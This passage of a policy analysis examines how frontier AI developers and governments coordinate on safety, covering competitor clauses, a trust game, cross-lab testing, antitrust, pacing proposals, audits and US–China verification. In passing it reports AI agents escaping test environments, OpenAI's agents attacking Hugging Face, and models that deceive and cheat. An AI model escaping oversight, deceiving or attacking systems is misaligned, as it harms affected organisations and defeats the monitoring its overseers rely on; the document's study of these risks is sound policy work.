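| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
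| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The list leaves out a close race in which some competitors are careful and others are not, which is probably the most likely situation. If Anthropic has four close rivals and three have excellent safeguards, the fourth's poor safeguards are enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the other three. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in cases the list does not cover. The policy also defines a "highly capable" model as one past its threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic did not think it had reached in August.

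The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to justify its decisions by pointing to competitors. A developer may make a marginal risk argument, which holds that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If such an argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. If Anthropic also thinks the industry's models pose a high risk overall, the report must set out what the company knows about competitors' safeguards.

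Google DeepMind has stated the principle more generally. In version 3.0 of its framework, it called the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and described protection as "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. In a February 2025 edition, it warned that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The latest edition, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dates from April 2026.

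The case for such clauses is strongest for misuse. If a rival releases an equally capable model without a filter against weapons questions, an attacker can use that model instead. A strict filter on OpenAI's model would then prevent little harm, and the legitimate customers it frustrates might switch to the rival's.

The argument is much weaker for dangers that begin inside a company. A rival's careless monitoring does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape from a test, so each developer that relaxes its monitoring adds a separate chance of an accident. A competitor clause could exclude safeguards against these dangers, but OpenAI's published clause does not.

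A developer also has to know that its rival's safeguards are weaker. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, which predates Anthropic's current policy, found that six companies' frameworks referred to marginal risk. It warned that companies may lack the information to judge that risk. A company losing customers to a rival may also accept little evidence that the rival's safeguards are weaker.

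One company's exception can also trigger the next. Suppose three developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, and one cuts its filter to 90% to save money. The second invokes its competitor clause and drops to 92%. The third, citing two weaker rivals, drops to 93%. The second and third can truthfully say that they are still stricter than the first, but they let through eight and seven times as many dangerous requests as before. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, mainly because the company has to announce each step, but they would not stop it if every company judged its own contribution to the risk to be small.

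### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how much a developer needs to trust its rival. Two developers each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one developer.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | 4 | 0 |
| Developer drops it | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will keep the safeguard with probability p, keeping its own is worth 4p on average. Dropping it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Keeping the safeguard is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two thirds. A developer that puts the chance at 50% expects 2 from keeping the safeguard and 2.5 from dropping it. It therefore drops the safeguard, although both companies would do better if both kept theirs.

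Now suppose an outside reviewer checks the rival. Of the companies that keep the safeguard, 95% pass the check, but so do 30% of those that have dropped it. Among 200 companies, half of them compliant, 95 compliant and 30 non-compliant companies would pass. A company that passes has a 76% chance (95 out of 125) of being compliant, which is enough for the developer to keep its own safeguard. If 70% of non-compliant companies passed, the chance would be only about 58% (95 out of 165).

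| What the developer knows | Chance that the rival keeps the safeguard | Value of keeping | Value of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| The rival passed the stricter check | 76% | 3.04 | 2.76 |
| The rival passed the laxer check | 58% | 2.30 | 2.58 |

A pass on the laxer check is evidence of compliance, but not enough to change what the developer should do. To change that decision here, a check has to catch more than about half of the companies that have dropped the safeguard. The developer's initial confidence also matters. If it began only 30% confident that its rival was complying, a pass on the stricter check would raise that to only 58%.

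Verification helps in this game because each developer wants to keep the safeguard if the other does. Axios calls the real situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder problem. If dropping the safeguard alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a developer would do better to drop it whatever its rival did, and proof of the rival's honesty would not help. If dropping the safeguard always brought a penalty of more than 1, a developer would again do better to keep it when its rival did. With a penalty of more than 2, it would do better to keep the safeguard whatever its rival did. Whether better checks are worth paying for therefore depends partly on whether developers want to match one another's caution or take advantage of it.

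The game leaves out a great deal. Real developers have several rivals, and one defector may be enough to spoil the benefit. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep the safeguard, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of two thirds. Developers also face this choice repeatedly, so a company might keep a safeguard this year to avoid retaliation next year. A rival may drop the safeguard soon after passing a check, or keep only part of it. Developers don't know one another's payoffs, and the game doesn't count losses to the public, which might be far larger than either company's if both dropped the safeguard.

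The required level of trust also depends on how much a cautious company loses when it acts alone. If being the only company to keep the safeguard were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. Making safeguards less burdensome can therefore partly substitute for improving checks.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when unsure, in up to 70%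 of cases on one test, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

A rival is a useful tester because it has expertise most outside reviewers lack and little commercial reason to flatter the company it tests. But the exercise tested how finished models behaved, not whether either company kept its promises. A developer that had stopped monitoring its internal agents or neglected the security of its weights could have passed every test. For commitments like these, the exercise is at best comparable to the laxer check in the game.

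Such cooperation can also be fragile. A few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum provides a more regular channel. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats, and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a way around its filters, the others can test whether it works on theirs. This improves safety without requiring much trust, because the recipient can check the warning itself. But a company can't learn from a warning whether its rivals have fixed the flaw.

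Checking whether a rival keeps its safety commitments would often require access to trade secrets. Details of a monitoring system might reveal how a company trains its models, and a list of its largest training runs would reveal its plans. An outside reviewer could solve part of this problem by examining both companies against the same standard and telling each only whether the other met it. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its agreement with OpenAI does not cover compliance, so Anthropic cannot yet get this kind of answer about its closest rival.

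### What antitrust law allows

Competition law limits what developers can promise one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court might see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. A good motive might not make the slowdown legal, since in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that defended its ban on competitive bidding among members as necessary for public safety.

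According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research partial protection.

Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause concern, and the current head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has pointed to that statement as relevant to AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they lack broader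 guidance because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by mid-2026.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek both new regulation and permission to coordinate. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's product reaches the market. But this is a better reason to oppose letting companies set the threshold in private than to oppose cooperation on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

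On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a government waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

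Lehane described that work as cooperation on safety, which is different from agreeing to slow down, and Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs may therefore struggle to prove their case. But lawyers at all four companies now have a reason to discourage the frank conversations that would help rivals trust each other.

Companies can still copy good practices without agreeing to anything. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI. This mechanism also works only for practices that recruits can see.

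### The proposals to slow down

By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that a pause would hold only if the leading developers joined it and could credibly show that they had slowed (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In September, Amodei (2026) developed this argument into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He considered it urgent because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

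Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that it was. He did not propose that developers stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems in them, and he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

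The plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Putting evaluators first makes sense because a company cannot rely on a rival's promise to slow down until someone can check it. Holland & Knight notes that the second step might include limits on the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

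Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support. But Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new ones. It also quoted Amodei's view that regulating all US frontier developers would be the most effective method because it would cover unwilling companies.

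OpenAI has since proposed shared capability thresholds. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and has published changes in its own models' scores. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not said where the first threshold should be or how to pass it. РБК-Украина reports that OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September despite the competitive disadvantage.

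These unilateral pauses show some willingness to make sacrifices, but rivals cannot base their plans on them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment,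 Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody outside had seen the original date. Anthropic had already told investors in an October 26 share filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The filing is some evidence of the delay, and it is more credible than an essay because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. METR's embedded team could also confirm when the training run starts, if its agreement with Anthropic allows it to publish the date.

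A rival also needs to know how much the delay slows Anthropic down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the forecasting model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Lifland's group favours a full pause on AI research and development, so it has a reason to find smaller measures inadequate, and its forecasts depend on very uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research. But its estimate does not contradict Amodei, because a six-week delay can matter commercially and still barely change when a dangerous capability arrives.

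The same model suggests that waiting periods would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the compulsory wait are generous, because they assume that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

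For rivals, the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would hold back when it had much more to lose. A company that meant to race later might also announce a delay that sets its progress back by two or three days. The announcement may also have helped Anthropic's share price, which rose by 15.9% that day, although funds also had to buy the shares then because the stock was joining a major index.

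The waiting period will be harder to check than the delay because Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and many experiments could count as either safety or capabilities research. A rival that wanted to rely on the 14-day rule would need an evaluator to see how the new model was used and decide which experiments were exempt. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A reviewer could check this cap through compute accounting, once the method is reliable enough.

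## What can regulators promise developers, and when can they rely on each other?

A government could examine the secrets of several rival developers without competing with any of them. But developers will cooperate fully only if they expect the government to keep those secrets, protect the models they hand over, use what it learns only for the agreed purpose, and keep the rules stable long enough for them to plan.

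Suppose a developer discovers a way past its weapons filter, and government testers could help fix it. The company values their help at $5 million but would lose $200 million if the details leaked to attackers or competitors. If it puts the chance of a leak at 5%, its expected loss is $10 million and it keeps quiet. At 2%, the expected loss is $4 million and it asks for help. The figures are invented, but they show how a modest doubt about confidentiality can outweigh a real benefit. A legal duty to report the flaw would only partly solve this, because a company that distrusts the regulator can still answer its questions narrowly and volunteer nothing.

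### What the testing agreements offer

The US government tests unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed, and staff from other agencies may take part, in classified facilities if necessary. The government therefore holds, or has access to, versions that no developer would want stolen.

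The agreements give CAISI no power to demand a model or delay its release. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2024 versions, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that the full text was not public and that the announcement set no consequences for ignoring a bad result. NIST's 2026 announcement also omits the terms, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the government has promised in return for access.

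The UK's AI Security Institute works similarly. Leading developers pledged in 2023 to let it test their models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. Haven found it unclear whether OpenAI had given the institute any model before release. The UK government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are public but not legally binding. Microsoft announced its own agreement with the institute in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

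President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is more explicit about what developers get. It makes the government's early access to a model subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. That list covers most of what a developer would ask for, but the order leaves the details to a later framework. As is standard for executive orders, it also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court. A company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its own agreement or on older laws. Those laws offer some protection, since a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime, and the government can withhold confidential business information from public records requests.

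Limits on how an agency uses what developers share may matter as much as secrecy. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to fall within the framework. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by hacking, so a developer might want a promise that the agency will not keep a model, or the software flaws the model finds, for its own operations. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the framework in August without disclosing the document, the measures or a start date.

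Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do well (or badly) on them. Hiding the rules that protect the companies is harder to justify. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments. It also wants public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that will get models early, since a model might leak from any of them.

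### Rules that change every year

Stability is the promise the US government has had the most trouble keeping. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May 2026 draft of Trump's order gave the government 90 days of early access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed version allows 30 days. It also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence, but in the same month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

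Anthropic has particular reason to be wary. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that Anthropic was renegotiating its testing agreement during this dispute. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon used information from the tests, but a developer deciding how much to tell one agency will consider what other agencies might do with the information.

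CAISI also had no permanent legal status when it signed these agreements, so a president could close it or give its files to another agency. A statute could fix this by stating who may see a developer's material, for what purpose, and what happens to it if the agency closes. Congress could still change the law, but it would have to do so publicly, and a developer harmed by a breach could have a legal right to enforce.

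### Should passing an audit bring legal protection?

Developers might also disclose more if the law limited how others could use the information against them. US aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish anyone unless they involve crimes or accidents, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. An AI regulator could make the same offer to a developer that promptly reports an agent's escape from a test environment, but it could still punish the developer using evidence from other sources.

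A more generous proposal would protect developers from lawsuits if they follow an approved standard or pass an audit. Without this protection, a victim's lawyers can use the faults recorded in a thorough audit against the developer, so developers have a reason to hire auditors who find little. Protection would reverse this incentive. Small developers would also know in advance how much caution is enough, which courts applying ordinary negligence law usually decide only after someone gets hurt.

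The main objection is that the protection can continue after the evidence behind it is out of date. Suppose an auditor approves a company's monitoring software in March and the company replaces it in June. In September, one of the company's AI agents steals patient records from a hospital, and the new software misses it. If the audit protects the company from liability for a year, the hospital cannot recover its losses from the company, even though nobody audited the software that failed.

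Medical devices show what can justify strong protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, that full approval by the FDA bars most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and a manufacturer cannot make a change that affects safety without going back to the agency. AI audits have neither feature yet. The Illinois audit, for example, will check whether a company follows its own framework, which the company can rewrite at any time. If passing the audit brought immunity, a vague framework would be both easier to satisfy and legally safer than a precise one.

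A 2018 Ohio law gives companies that suffer data breaches a weaker form of protection. A company has a defence against certain lawsuits if it can prove that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised standard, and it has a year to catch up when the standard changes. This seems a better model for AI, because a court would look at the safeguards in place when the harm occurred. An old audit could support the company's case but would not decide it. The defence would give developers less certainty than immunity, so it would probably encourage somewhat less disclosure.

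### Three ways to rely on another regulator

A developer that operates in many places would rather not repeat the same process for each regulator. Regulators can spare it some of this work by accepting one another's documents, findings or laws.

Accepting documents requires the least trust, because a regulator reads a report written for someone else but reaches its own conclusion. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, have done something like this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the group's shared test methods and quality rules, every member accepts the laboratory's data, but each decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. OpenAI's single governance framework for California and the EU saves work in the same way, although AI does not yet have shared test methods that would make the evidence comparable.

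A regulator that accepts another's findings has to trust its competence as well as its paperwork. The United States and the EU agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA first assessed the inspectors of every EU country, which took until July 2019.

This kind of reliance removes a second chance to catch mistakes. If two regulators review a company independently and each misses a given fault 30% of the time, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If the second simply accepts the first one's finding, both will miss it 30% of the time. Aviation regulators around the world had largely relied on the US approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the crashes, the European regulator did its own review of the design and let the aircraft return to service about two months later than the US regulator did.

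The strongest form of reliance is treating another jurisdiction's law as equivalent, because a company can then follow that law instead of the local one. This recognition can end suddenly. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, mainly because US surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. Each time, thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

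### California, New York, Illinois and Washington

The three state laws are similar enough that a developer could send much the same documents to each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that their definitions of catastrophic risk are virtually identical and that the states have in effect created a national standard. Where the laws differ, as on deadlines for reporting incidents, a developer can usually satisfy all three by meeting the strictest requirement.

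Findings will be harder to share because only Illinois requires an audit. California's attorney general could still use the published audit report to decide where to investigate, since California also enforces a developer's own framework. But a favourable report should not end a Californian investigation if the state has no say in who the auditor is or what evidence the auditor examines.

All three states let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. California allows this only for incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal standard to mandate outside audits at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. None of the three accepts compliance with another state's law as a substitute for its own, so reporting to New York does not satisfy a developer's duty to report to Illinois.

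A draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would preempt, or override, state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws in all three states would become federal matters.

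The case for preemption is that a handful of companies selling the same models nationwide should not have to answer to 50 regulators. This burden is still small because the three existing laws are so alike, but it could grow as more states legislate. Preemption is risky because Congress might remove the state rules before a federal replacement works. If preemption took effect in July 2027, Illinois could not begin its audits until July 2030 unless Congress let the provision lapse early. A federal audit could take their place, but Obernolte and Trahan put their safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Illinois's approach is safer because the state defers only to a federal standard that includes an audit.

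The three-year limit gives Congress a chance to correct a mistake, but a developer planning its compliance for 2030 would not know whether the state laws were about to return.

### One audit report, two regulators

Suppose an Illinois auditor reports in 2029 that a developer substantially complied with its framework during the previous year. The developer sends the same redacted report to Illinois and to the European Commission's AI Office and asks both to accept it.

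| | Illinois | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Presumed to include those above 10^25 |
| Question to answer | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Did it meet the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk? |
| Harms that count | A single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, arising in certain ways | A wider range, which under the Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation of people |
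| Evidence the regulator needs | The law asks for a redacted report | Enough detail to judge the safeguards themselves |

The report answers Illinois's question, but it may not be enough for the AI Office. It may omit a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and it cannot show that the developer dealt with manipulation if the framework never mentioned it. An auditor could truthfully find full compliance in both cases.

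Access to evidence is the hardest problem to fix. If the AI Office doubts a finding, it cannot get the missing passages from Illinois, because the state has only the redacted copy. It would have to use its own powers to demand the records from the company, which would use up much of the time saved by sharing the report. In the other direction, EU law lets the Commission share confidential information only with foreign regulators with which it has an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. A promise that encourages developers to disclose information to one regulator can therefore stop that regulator from helping another.

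The AI Office could still use part of the report. If the auditor lists each claim separately, with the models, dates and records behind it, the office might accept the finding that the company monitored a sample of 150 runs, and then do its own examination of manipulation. An overall verdict of "substantial compliance" is much less useful to a regulator that has to answer a different question.

### Governments that do not trust each other

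Illinois and the EU disagree about rules, but neither expects the other to forge an audit. The United States and China cannot make that assumption, and so far neither has accepted any outside check on its AI developers. Four international statements from the autumn of 2026 show how little checking governments have agreed to:

| Statement | What it promises | What checking it provides for |
|---|---|---|
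| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Nothing binding; 22 leaders call for compulsory testing before release and common standards | Asks UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification" |
| US–China summit in Washington, September | Regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | None |
| Paris Call, November | Common evaluation methods, shared findings, incident warnings and ways to shut models down | Independent evaluation of models "where appropriate"; no inspectors, deadlines or penalties |
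| US–China talks in Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, according to a US official | None |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has the most ambitious proposal for verification, but no American or Chinese leader signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta also did not sign the Paris Call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

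The signatories of the Paris Call have published slightly different versions of it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification in its list of areas that urgently need results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence. The difference has no legal effect because the declaration isn't binding, but it is odd that the signatories didn't settle whether to include verification.

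Some of the Paris promises could still be useful. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models even during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help regulators accept one another's documents. But they promised to support independent evaluation only in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing anything. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such statements fail without regulators to follow them up.

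The United States and China have promised each other less. Before President Xi's visit in September, Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI and wrote that "Our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Department of Justice (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026)). The two sides did agree to the talks and the incident channel, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

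After the US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included this, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency said Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but each side could later deny having agreed to it.

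Even a signed treaty on human control of military AI would be hard to verify. Satellite images that reveal missile silos can't show whether an officer considered a target or just clicked to approve a machine's choice. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have yet to define a major military action or say how much human involvement is enough. Verification would need something like AAL-4, the highest assurance level, and neither military is likely to let the other inspect its command systems.

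The incident channel needs much less trust. If Washington warns Beijing that an American agent has escaped and is attacking Chinese servers, Chinese engineers can look for the attack themselves. But silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that the other side is hiding an incident. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it.

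Each country can also test some of the other's models without permission. Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, and in 2025 CAISI downloaded models from one of them, DeepSeek, and published an evaluation. Such testing is possible only after release and reveals little about what happens inside the company. To check more than this, the two countries would need methods that both accept. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let American AI companies, universities and think tanks develop safety measures, testing protocols and verification methods with Chinese counterparts. That work could start before either government agreed to any limit.
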